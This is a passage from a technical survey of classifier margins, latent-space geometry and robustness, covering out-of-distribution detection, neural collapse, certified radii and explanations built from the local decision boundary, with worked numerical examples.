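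r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of 2.64 is enough. Hein and colleagues called it an important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee.

### Wide margins where there are no data

The input margin also grows along the ray. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so each lead has a finite Lipschitz constant L. The input margin is at least m/L, where m is the winning class's lead, so it grows without limit as m does.

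The linear classifier from the start can also be confident far from its training data. The point (2, 1) lies at distance 1 from the boundary, while the point (200, 100) has a score of 120 + 80 − 1 = 199 and lies at distance 199. If all the training data lie within 10 units of the origin, they provide no evidence about the second point, yet its logit, probabilistic and input margins are all far larger. The distance is exact, so a better search or a stricter proof would not change it. A wide margin shows that a small disturbance cannot change the label, but not that the label is right or that the input belongs to any of the classes.

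### Experiments with images

Hein and colleagues first tested the theorem without the limits on pixel values. They multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. They then moved the pixel values of the scaled images back into the valid range. In all four networks, confidence stayed above 95% for more than 98% of the resulting images. The theorem does not imply this second result, which is an observation about these networks.

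They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. In the first method, half of each training batch consisted of noise images, and a penalty pushed the predicted probabilities for these images towards equality. The second method, ACET, changed each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to find the version with the highest confidence, and applied the penalty to that version. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10, for which the lowest possible value is 0.100.

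| Images | Ordinary training | With noise images | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise optimised for high confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

Test error hardly differed between the three networks. The SVHN results are the most encouraging, because neither method used house numbers in training. Confidence did not fall at all on CIFAR-100, which contains small colour photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues found that confidence was generally harder to reduce on images with a similar structure.

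The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET, because they are still ReLU networks. ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

### Measuring distance to the data in latent space

Distance to the training data might reveal an unfamiliar input when distance to the decision boundary cannot. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that softmax confidence can be high for abnormal inputs far from the decision boundary, so they measure a distance in the latent space instead. "Out-of-distribution" inputs come from a different source than the training data.

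Their method computes the average latent representation μ_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the representations spread around their class averages in each direction. The score of a new input x with representation h(x) is

M(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The expression after the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where the classes spread widely. An input counts as unfamiliar if its score falls below a threshold.

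In a two-dimensional latent space, two classes might be centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second. The boundary halfway between them is the vertical axis. The points (5, 0) and (2, 3) are both 3 units from the second centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are 9 and 1, so (5, 0) is much more unusual for that class. The point (20, 0) has a latent margin of 20, ten times that of a typical member of the class, but its squared Mahalanobis distance from the second centre is 324, so it is unlike anything in either class.

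Lee and colleagues justify the formula with the Gaussian model. If every class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, the ideal class probabilities are a softmax over linear scores, which is what the last layer of a network computes. But clouds of other shapes can give the same probabilities, so Lee and colleagues claim only that the representations might be Gaussian.

The full method also changes each input slightly in the direction that raises its score, scores it again, and combines scores from several layers using fitted weights. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images the method detected when applied to a 34-layer ResNet, at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. LSUN is a set of photographs of scenes.

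| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Highest probability | Mahalanobis, tuned on the unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis, tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 45.4% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

For the fourth column, Lee and colleagues tuned the method on 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset they used for testing. A real user rarely knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. For the last column, they tuned it on adversarial examples instead, and the method still beat the highest probability every time, but by much less on CIFAR-100. Much of the success also comes from the refinements, as the plain formula on the last hidden layer caught only 54.5% in the first row.

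### Where the Mahalanobis score fails

An unfamiliar image that resembles one of the training classes can have a representation close to that class's average. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) identified this as a frequent failure, for example between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. Its correction fits one more Gaussian to all the training data together and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class, so that features that make an input equally unusual for every class count for less. This improved detection scores by up to 15% on genetic sequences. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this relative distance becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations are hard to estimate.

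*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the score on 44 ImageNet models and five unfamiliar datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the original score wrongly accepted an average of 42.5% of unfamiliar ones, and the relative version 41.8%. The 2021 correction therefore made little difference at this scale. More accurate networks were not always better at detection. A SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet wrongly accepted 41.6% of unfamiliar images, while a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy wrongly accepted 25.7%.

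They traced the failures to the lengths of the latent representations. In a Gaussian cloud with 1,024 dimensions, almost all points of a class should have nearly the same length. In SwinV2 the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, and images with short representations got high scores whether or not they were familiar. An image of a single colour produces little activity in the network and therefore a short representation, so the detector often accepted it.

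Müller and Hein's correction first divides each representation by its length. This reduced the average rate of wrong acceptance from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the rate for SwinV2 from 41.6% to 26.7%. In tests on 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, three models failed 5, 10 and 14 tests before the correction and none after it. Three of the 44 models did not improve, and two of those were trained with a recipe that already produced representations of regular length.

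The best model still accepted 17.7% of the unfamiliar images. Some of these were mislabelled, because most of the five datasets contain a few images that belong to the training classes. Researchers had removed such images from one dataset, and the lowest acceptance rate there was still 18.4%, so mislabelling does not explain most of the remaining errors.

The correction also discards the length of the latent representation, which matters for the ReLU theorem. Far along a ray, a ReLU network's latent representation keeps its direction and only gets longer. In the two-dimensional example, dividing by length turns both (2, 0) and (20, 0) into (1, 0), so a typical member of the class and a point far outside it get the same corrected score. The original score would separate them easily. This may not matter for valid images, where the correction clearly helps, but for unbounded inputs such as sensor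 readings, length could be the best available sign that an input is far from the training data.

### Modelling the images of each class

A generative classifier estimates how likely each class is to produce a given image and chooses the class with the highest likelihood. If an image fits none of the classes, all the likelihoods are low, which distinguishes it from an image that fits two classes equally well. Softmax probabilities cannot make this distinction because they always sum to 1.

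Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, trained generative classifiers on ImageNet. One that put a lot of weight on modelling the images reached 67.3% accuracy, against 77.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Among predictions made with at least 99.7% confidence, however, the generative classifier got about 1.2% wrong and the ResNet 2.0%. Putting more weight on classification raised accuracy to as much as 76.3%, but also raised the error rate among these confident predictions to about 1.5%.

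Low likelihood is not a reliable sign of an unfamiliar image either. Mackowiak and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models gave some unfamiliar images unnaturally high likelihoods. They therefore flag images with unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

### Margins as measures of reliability

Some recent work offers a margin as a direct measure of how far to trust a prediction. Das and colleagues use the Fisher–Rao distance from the predicted probabilities to complete certainty in the predicted class. If the highest probability is p, their reliability score is

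R = exp(−λd), with d = 2 arccos(√p)

where λ sets how quickly reliability falls. They send predictions with a low R to a person.

They tested this on a network that sorts adeno-associated viruses, which carry genes in gene therapy, into three classes by their cargo. The system deferred 34.5% of the cases, and these contained 72.5% of the errors. Deferring the same share at random would have caught about 34.5% of the errors. The error rate was 6.9% on the remaining cases, compared with 16.8% when no cases were deferred. Calibration alone raised accuracy only from 83.2% to 83.5%. It could change some labels because it adjusts each class separately, whereas a single temperature shared by all classes would leave the labels unchanged.

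The test shows that confidence can usefully rank familiar cases, but not that the geometry helps. The score R depends only on the highest probability, p, and always rises with it, so a threshold on R defers exactly the same cases as a suitable threshold on p. Far along a ray in a ReLU network, p tends to 1 and R to its maximum, so the score would rate such an input as completely reliable.

Tachibana, Nagasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification*, studied when to adjust predicted probabilities for the fact that some cell types are more common in patients than in the training data. They used 185,432 labelled cell images from 303 colorectal cancer specimens. For each cell type, they compared how similar its latent representations were to one another and to those of other types.

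A model based mainly on this separability explained 87.6% of the variation in classification performance. Tachibana and colleagues also report that separability had 412 times the influence of the mismatch in frequencies. That figure is the ratio of two regression coefficients, 1.650 and 0.004, so it depends on the units of the two measures unless they have the same scale. Separability was much less useful for predicting which cases needed the adjustment, with a detection score of 0.610, where 0.5 is guessing. It is also a property of a whole cell type, so it can suggest that a network generally confuses two kinds of cell, but a pathologist cannot use it to judge whether the cell on the screen is of a kind the network has never seen.

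## Class clusters in the last hidden layer as evidence of robustness

If training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples, the representations of each class in the latent space shrink towards a single point, and these points spread out evenly. The latent space alone cannot establish that the network is robust, although this arrangement suggests it.

### Neural collapse

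Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named this pattern neural collapse. The terminal phase is the part of training after the error on the training examples reaches zero. They describe four changes in the last hidden layer and the linear layer that follows it:

1. The variation within each class becomes negligible, as the representations converge on their class mean.
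2. The class means, measured from the average of all the means, become equally long and equally far apart.
3. The weight vector of each class lines up with the mean of that class.
4. The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

Each change has a simple measure. For the first, divide the average squared distance of the representations from their class means by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. The result falls to zero as the classes collapse. For the second, compute the cosine of the angle between each pair of means. If C vectors of equal length add up to zero and all pairs have the same cosine, that cosine must be

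−1 / (C − 1)

With three classes the means are 120 degrees apart, and with ten classes about 96 degrees. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame. One can measure the third change by scaling the weight vectors and the means to the same overall size and calculating how far apart they are. One can measure the fourth by counting the inputs to which the network gives a different label from that of the nearest mean.

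The fourth change follows from the two before it if the final layer's biases are all equal. The squared distance from a representation h to the mean μ_k is ‖h‖² − 2μ_k·h + ‖μ_k‖². All the means have the same length, so the nearest one has the largest μ_k·h. The weights are proportional to the means, so the class with the nearest mean also has the highest logit.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that researchers have observed neural collapse across many datasets and architectures. The collapse is gradual and begins before the terminal phase of training, so networks differ in how collapsed they are.

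Perfect collapse gives every training example the same latent margin. Suppose ten class means each lie 10 units from the overall mean. Any two class means are then 10 × √(20/9) ≈ 14.9 units apart. The boundary between them runs halfway, so every training example has a latent margin of about 7.45. No other arrangement of ten means at that distance from the overall mean would put the closest pair further apart.

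Even when the gap between class clusters is wide, a small change to the input may still carry a representation across it. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* says that experiments by Papyan and colleagues did link the terminal phase of training to greater robustness, better generalization and better interpretability. A 2026 review, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, also describes neural collapse as often beneficial. But longer training changes the whole network, so even if robustness improves in the terminal phase, the clusters may not be the cause.

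The clusters may not extend to new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in which neural collapse does not hold on the test images. In several other settings, networks with more collapse on the training data performed worse on test data or on new tasks. Latent margins measured on training images can therefore be a poor guide to the latent margins of other images.

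### Straight boundaries in the embedding

Yao (2022), in *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, plotted the decision boundary in the latent space, or embedding, of VGG-19. Yao took the 512-value representations of all the cats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set and used the two directions in which they varied most as the axes of a plane. To colour each point in the plane, Yao averaged the full representations of the nearest training images and passed the average to the network's final layer.

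In the finished network, the boundary between cats and dogs was nearly straight, with a wide gap between the two classes. Earlier versions had blurred, irregular boundaries, even one that classified 99.48% of the training images correctly. Yao found the finished network's simple boundary surprising, because classifiers that fit their training data too closely usually have complicated ones.

The straight border is less surprising because the final layer is linear. In the latent space, the boundary between cat and dog is a flat hyperplane throughout training, and even before it starts. The irregular borders of the earlier versions came from averaging the representations of cats and dogs that overlapped in the plane. Training rearranged the images around the boundary until a single direction could separate all the training images.

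The clean picture also did not show the network's errors. The training images of cats and dogs no longer overlapped, but test accuracy was about 87% for cats and 96% for the best class. Yao concludes that the final boundary cannot explain why some classes do worse than others, and that the overlaps in earlier versions are more informative. With a low learning rate, a clean border also separated the training images, but many test images lay on or across it.

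### Converting a latent margin into an input radius

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input x into its representation h(x). If it has Lipschitz constant L, a latent margin of m, like a lead in the logits, guarantees that the label cannot change within an input distance of

m / L

A latent margin m of 3 guarantees an input radius of 0.3 if L is 10, but only 0.003 if L is 1,000. Without an upper limit on L, the margin guarantees nothing about inputs. The ratio m/L also doesn't depend on the scale of the representations, because multiplying every representation by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10.

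Neural collapse puts no useful limit on L. For example, a classifier with a single input feature x could have the encoder h(x) = tanh(1000x) and use the sign of h as its label. Suppose the training inputs range from 0.01 to 1 for one class and from −1 to −0.01 for the other. At x = 0.01, h(x) is tanh(10), which is within 0.00000001 of 1, so all the training representations are practically 1 or −1. The collapse is almost perfect and every latent margin is about 1, yet the input at 0.01 is only 0.01 from the boundary.

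The example also shows that collapse can destroy information about distance. The inputs at 0.01 and 1 have almost the same representation, and so almost the same latent and logit margins, although the second is a hundred times further from the boundary. The networks that Ngnawé and colleagues found to be nearly margin-consistent therefore cannot have collapsed their test images completely.

### ROBY: rating robustness from the clusters

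Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, rate a network's robustness from the distances between and within its clusters, without running an attack or estimating L. Their score takes four steps:

1. Compute the centre of each class in the latent space.
2. Compute D_a, the average distance of the members of class a from their centre.
3. For each pair of classes a and b, compute D_a + D_b minus the distance between the two centres.
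4. Rescale these values and average them over all the pairs.

A lower score is meant to indicate a more robust network. If two classes each have an average spread of 1 and their centres are 5 apart, the third step gives 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. If both spreads grow to 2, the result rises to −1. One equation in the paper reverses the sense of the spread term, but the published algorithm computes the score as above.

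Chen and colleagues trained ten architectures on each of three datasets and attacked them with PGD. The table gives the range over the ten networks, with ROBY computed from Euclidean distances.

| Dataset | ROBY score | Success of Euclidean attack | Success of max-norm attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 to 0.63 | 88% to 98% | 39% to 89% |
| MNIST | 0.29 to 0.73 | 89% to 97% | 66% to 99% |
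| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 to 0.69 | 91% to 99% | 80% to 100% |

On every dataset, the score ranked the ten networks in the same order as both attacks did. Its correlation with the success of the Euclidean attack was 0.97 or 0.98, and it took about 1% as long to compute. This agreement is remarkable for a method that uses no perturbed images, and the result would be worth replicating independently.

But the networks ranked by the score were nearly all fragile. The Euclidean attack fooled even the best of them on 88% of the images. A good score therefore means that a network is less fragile than those it was compared with, and it does not imply any distance within which an input is safe from attack.

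Networks with similar scores can also differ in robustness. A small fully connected network scored 0.550 on MNIST, and the max-norm attack succeeded on 99.98% of the images. A DenseNet scored slightly worse, at 0.567, but the attack succeeded on only 88%.

Adversarial training provides a harder test, because it normally moves the boundary away from the images. Chen and colleagues report that it improved the score, and it did for 29 of the 30 networks. But the median improvement was only about 0.02, while the scores of different architectures on MNIST differed by up to 0.43. One ResNet-50's score only fell from 0.4138 to 0.4133. Lower ROBY scores are supposed to mean more robustness, so an ordinary MobileNetV2 with a score of 0.29 on MNIST should be far more robust than an adversarially trained Inception-V2 with a score of 0.63. Yet the attack fooled the MobileNetV2 on 66% of the images.

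Chen and colleagues also computed the score from adversarial images. For 18 of the 30 ordinary networks the score got worse, rising from 0.29 to 0.61 for the MobileNetV2 on MNIST. It improved for the other 12. For example, the score of an Inception-V1 fell from 0.73 on the original digits to 0.57 on the adversarial ones, although the max-norm attack had succeeded on 99% of them. This may be because a strong attack pushes images deep into other classes, where they form tidy clusters under their new labels. The rescaling in the fourth step may also make the two sets of scores hard to compare. Either way, a network can have compact clusters even when an attack almost always succeeds.

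### Reserving latent directions for each class

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, design the clusters in advance. They divide the latent coordinates into equal blocks, one for each class. With 512 coordinates and 100 classes, each class gets five coordinates and 12 are left unassigned. Training adds a penalty equal to the average squared activation outside the correct class's block, so the network learns to keep each class in its own block.

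They then prove what they call certified robustness. Suppose that a representation h lies entirely in the block of its class y, and that the weight vector of every class lies in that class's own block. Each rival's logit w_k·h is then zero, and no change to h shorter than

the smallest value of w_y·h / ‖w_y − w_k‖ over all rivals k

can alter the label. This is the ordinary formula for the latent margin with the rival's logit set to zero. The proof perturbs the representation and says nothing about how far a change in the pixels can move it, so it certifies no radius in input space.

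Classes in separate blocks are 90 degrees apart, slightly less than the 90.6 degrees between 100 classes under full neural collapse. Samanta and colleagues argue that their design helps in another way, because the unused coordinates absorb perturbations.

Samanta and colleagues tested CCAR's robustness with attacks on images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. CCAR was more accurate than ordinary training under random noise and under the one-step fast gradient sign method, but the two were about equal under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD searches more thoroughly within the same limits, so this suggests that the decision boundary was still close to the images and that a single step was just less likely to find it. Samanta and colleagues also write that the geometry does not resist iterative attacks.

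CCAR's results on wrong training labels are better. On CIFAR-100 with 80% label noise, a linear classifier on the CCAR representations reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for ordinary training and 73.9% for a contrastive method, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. CCAR can therefore protect a network from errors in its training labels, but these results don't show that it makes the network resistant to perturbed inputs.

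### Certificates from Gaussian mixtures

Unlike CCAR, the method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the encoder's Lipschitz constant. It starts with FARE-4, an adversarially trained image encoder from other researchers, adds layers that shape each class into a Gaussian cloud, and then fits a mean and a covariance to each class. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance, after correcting for the cloud's size and how common the class is.

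The gap m between the two best scores gives a certified radius in the latent space. In the simplest case, two equally common classes have spherical clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres at a distance of c. The radius is then

m / 2c

If the centres are 4 apart and a representation lies exactly on one of them, the squared distances are 0 and 16. The gap is 16, so the radius is 16/8 = 2, the exact distance to the boundary halfway between the centres. When the clouds have different shapes, the boundary curves and the formula needs a further term.

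The input radius is the latent radius divided by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, so a latent radius of 2 and a constant of 10 give an input radius of 0.2. Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the constant from samples with CLEVER, which can miss places where the encoder is steep. If the estimate were 4 when the true constant was 10, the calculated input radius would be 0.5 instead of 0.2. The radius for images is therefore unproven, even though the latent radius has a proof.

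Another theorem allows for latent clusters that are not exactly Gaussian. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true latent distribution and the fitted one is at most ε, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2), or ten percentage points when ε = 0.02. Every class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet passed a statistical test for Gaussian shape, but the test does not provide a value for ε. The theorem also does not correct for a wrong Lipschitz constant.

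On CIFAR-10, the method's reported accuracy is 90.1% on unchanged images, and its certified accuracy is 84.5% at a radius of 0.25, 78.2% at 0.5 and 40.5% at 1. A version of randomized smoothing that includes adversarial training reached 81.0%, 54.4% and 34.8% at the same radii. On ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is 45.7%, compared with 67.0% for the best competitor, which first removes noise with a diffusion model. These comparisons are between the method's estimated radii and smoothing radii that hold with a known level of confidence.

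Emmanouilidis and colleagues also ran PGD on synthetic Gaussian mixtures, where certified accuracy came close to accuracy under attack. Those tests used no encoder, so they support the formula for the latent radius but not the conversion to images. Because FARE-4 was adversarially trained, the whole system may well resist attacks on images, but part of that resistance would come from the training rather than the shape of the clusters.

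### Guarantees in the latent space of a generator

An image generator works in the opposite direction from an encoder, turning a latent code z into an image g(z). A Lipschitz constant for a generator leads to a different kind of conclusion. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generator with Lipschitz constant L whose codes are d independent standard normal numbers. If no class contains more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label can change within a distance η is at least

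1 − √(π/2) exp(−η² / 2L²)

for every possible classifier. At η = 2L this share is 83%. Suppose that L is 1, d is 1,000 and images are on average as long as their codes, about 32 units. At least 83% of the images are then within 2 units of a decision boundary.

Fawzi and colleagues also show that the most robust classifiers in this setting have straight boundaries in the space of codes, though these boundaries may be highly curved in image space. Straight latent boundaries can therefore be the most robust possible and still run close to most of the images. The argument assumes that a smooth generator describes real images, and the codes are not the same as a classifier's last hidden layer.

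Zhang and colleagues used a generator to test concept bottleneck models. Such a model predicts named concepts, such as features of a bird, and then derives its label from them, so a person can see which concepts it used. The team compared a ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network. They generated images for two datasets, one with 200 bird species and one with ten everyday classes.

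They changed the images either by adding a small vector to the generator's code or by flipping individual concepts before it drew the image. Randomized smoothing certified that the label would stay the same for vectors within a given radius in the space of codes, or for up to a given number of flipped concepts.

Neither certificate gives a radius in pixel space. A radius r in code space covers only images that the generator can produce from codes within that radius. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L, those images all lie within Lr of the original, but the generator cannot produce most other images at the same distance. An ordinary adversarial perturbation of the pixels usually gives an image that the generator cannot produce.

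On the bird images, the ordinary network generally had larger certified radii in the space of codes than the bottleneck model. Zhang and colleagues then attacked the whole pipeline, including the generator, with one of the gradient attacks used in AutoAttack. The bottleneck model was less robust than the ordinary network to attacks on the concepts but more robust to attacks on the code, even though its certified radii for codes were generally smaller.

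Random changes did not clearly show which model was more stable. On the bird images, the bottleneck model changed its label more often than the ordinary network at every strength tested, but only the difference for five flipped concepts remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the original ten-class dataset, both models were almost perfectly stable. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of concepts in that dataset from 18 to 27, the bottleneck model was slightly more stable under the largest number of flips, with 9.29% of its labels changing, compared with 9.42% for the ordinary network. With 36 concepts, the bottleneck model was slightly less stable, with 3.11% of its labels changing, compared with 2.65%.

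Zhang and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks change where a model is sensitive without reliably making it less sensitive, and that interpretability and robustness are separate goals. They add that their tests do not replace attacks on pixels.

### Distances that track the source of the data

Latent distances can provide good evidence about how real data are arranged. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) studies encoders that turn small pieces of tissue images, called tiles, into latent representations. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and the representations reflect those differences as well as the biology. If one hospital supplies most of the tumours in a training set, a classifier may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour.

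For each tile, they find the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, at an average distance of d_same, and the five nearest tiles with a different diagnosis from the same hospital, at an average distance of d_diff. The distance between two tiles is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their representations, and tiles from the same slide do not count. The margin, called CRoMa, is

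(d_diff − d_same) / (d_diff + d_same)

The margin is positive when tiles with the same diagnosis are closer and negative when tiles from the same hospital are closer. At a margin of 0.2, the tiles with a different diagnosis are 1.5 times as far away as those with the same diagnosis. The margin depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change it.

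Grisi and colleagues computed the margin for 20 pathology encoders. The table shows results for five of them on 20,400 tiles from the tumour dataset Camelyon. The second and third columns show how accurately a tile's nearest neighbours predicted its diagnosis and its hospital.

| Encoder | Diagnosis | Hospital | Median margin | Tiles with zero or negative margin | Average of the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
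| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 |
| Midnight-12k | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 |

CONCH and Hibou-L are equally good at separating tumours from normal tissue, but almost every Hibou-L tile lies closer to tiles from its own hospital than to tiles with its own diagnosis. Measuring class separation alone would therefore miss a large difference between the two encoders. Even the best encoders had some tiles with negative margins. DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, was the least accurate at diagnosis, but its median margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders.

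Grisi and colleagues then tested whether the margin predicts failure as intended. They trained linear classifiers on the representations while making the hospital an increasingly reliable clue to the diagnosis. Encoders with larger median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on three datasets. On tissue from new sources, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.85. These results support the claim more directly than the attacks supported CCAR, because the test used the kind of change the claim is about.

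A simpler measure ranks encoders almost as well as CRoMa. On Camelyon, the accuracy with which neighbours predict the hospital had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the median margin. CRoMa's main advantage is that it gives a value for each tile, which could help researchers find vulnerable groups of patients, though Grisi and colleagues have not yet demonstrated that use.

The margin does not measure how far a tile is from a decision boundary, so an encoder with a high margin could still be easy to fool with altered pixels. It also requires a label for the source of variation, so it cannot be used to detect that an encoder groups tissue by scanner if nobody recorded which scanner produced each slide. Grisi and colleagues recommend the margin for spotting encoders that are likely to learn shortcuts, but say it does not replace testing on data from other institutions.

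## Explaining a single decision by the nearby boundary

Clusters and average margins describe a whole network, but a person affected by a decision usually wants to know why a particular input got its label. Describing the decision boundary near that input is one way to answer, because the boundary determines which small changes to the input would have altered the label.

### Is describing the boundary an explanation?

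*Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (Vlassopoulos et al., 2020) argues that an explanation of a classifier should depend only on its decision boundary. Its example is a person refused a mortgage, who may not care that a better credit score would have lowered the estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but probably does care what would have changed the bank's decision. Many classifiers are also poorly calibrated, so small differences in probability may mean little.

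In *How to Explain Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021) present a theorem that interpreting a classifier is equivalent to knowing its decision boundary. They define an interpretation as an explainable model that gives every input the same label as the classifier. The boundary divides the input space into regions, and a list of those regions with their labels is such a model. Conversely, any model that agrees with the classifier on every input has the same boundary.

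The weak point is how Dong and colleagues use the word "explainable". They apply it to every piecewise-linear model, but nobody could read the full list of regions of a large ReLU network. Even a short description can be meaningless to people, like the weights of the logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s. A description of the boundary therefore explains a decision only if it is brief and uses terms the person understands.

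### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, produces a brief description by fitting a simple model around one input x₀:

1. Generate many altered versions of x₀ by changing its features at random.
2. Record the classifier's predicted probability for each version.
3. Give each version x the weight exp(−‖x − x₀‖² / σ²), so that closer versions count for more.
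4. Fit a linear function to the probabilities using these weights. Its coefficients are the explanation.

σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, a version at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 has 0.02.

LIME describes how the probability changes around x₀, which may differ from what would change the label. If x₀ is far from the boundary, most of the heavily weighted versions share its label. A larger σ gives more weight to versions from the other class, but may also include several parts of a curved boundary. When Vlassopoulos and colleagues applied LIME to two crescent-shaped groups of points, its line averaged different parts of the boundary and fitted none of them well.

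### Approximating the nearest part of the boundary

Their own method, local decision boundary approximation (DBA), takes its samples around the boundary instead of around x₀. For images it needs two preparations. The researchers train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild the image from it. The space of these codes is the VAE's latent space, which is separate from the classifier's. They then take images that people have annotated with attributes, such as whether a face is smiling, and train a simple model to predict each attribute from the code. The explanation takes five steps:

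1. Encode x₀ and find the training images of the other class whose codes are nearest.
2. On the line from x₀'s code to each of these codes, use repeated halving to find a point where the classifier's label changes.
3. Keep the boundary point nearest to x₀.
4. Generate 500 codes around this point by strengthening and weakening the attributes, rebuild an image from each code, and record the classifier's labels.
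5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts these labels from the attributes. Its coefficients show which attributes would do most to change the label.

The method repeats the last two steps with sampling areas of different sizes and keeps the result whose direction reaches the boundary soonest.

Searching among the VAE's codes keeps the images fairly realistic but limits what the explanation can cover. The VAE cannot rebuild most adversarial perturbations, so an image might be very close to the boundary in pixel space while its explanation involves only a smile. The classifier also labels the rebuilt images, not the originals. In an experiment with artificial flowers, 90% of the test images kept their labels when rebuilt, up from 74% before the researchers changed how they selected the VAE. They evaluated the method only on images that kept their labels.

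### A test with known answers

The flower images made it possible to check explanations against a known rule. A program drew each flower from five numbers between 0 and 1: petal length, petal width, sepal length, sepal width and colour. A flower belonged to class A if

0.33 × (petal length + petal width + colour) < 0.5

and

0.33 × (petal length + petal width + sepal length) > 0.4

and to class B otherwise. A convolutional network trained on 4,000 of these images classified 98.75% of 2,000 test images correctly, so its boundary must have followed the rule closely on such images.

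Vlassopoulos and colleagues compared the coefficients in each explanation with those in the rule using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives averages over 50 test images. CEM-MAF searches for a similar image of the other class, and the global model is a single linear model for all flowers.

| Method | Match with the nearest plane in the rule | Match with the better-fitting plane | Distance to the boundary in the VAE's latent space |
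|---|---|---|---|
| DBA | 0.858 | 0.925 | 0.6 |
| LIME with the same VAE and attributes | 0.570 | 0.719 | 1.0 |
| CEM-MAF | 0.458 | 0.640 | 1.0 |
| Global model | 0.403 | 0.454 | 1.8 |

Crossing the nearest plane does not always change the class. A flower with a colour of 1 and values of 0.3 for petal length, petal width and sepal length fails both conditions, with totals of 0.528 and 0.297, so crossing only one of the planes would leave it in class B.

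This is stronger evidence than a picture that looks plausible, because the correct answer was fixed in advance. However, the test favours DBA because it measures how well each method describes the boundary, while LIME is designed to describe probabilities. When the researchers removed the images and the VAE and gave both methods the five numbers directly, the match with the better-fitting plane was 0.998 for DBA and 0.773 for LIME, so most of the gap came from the methods themselves.

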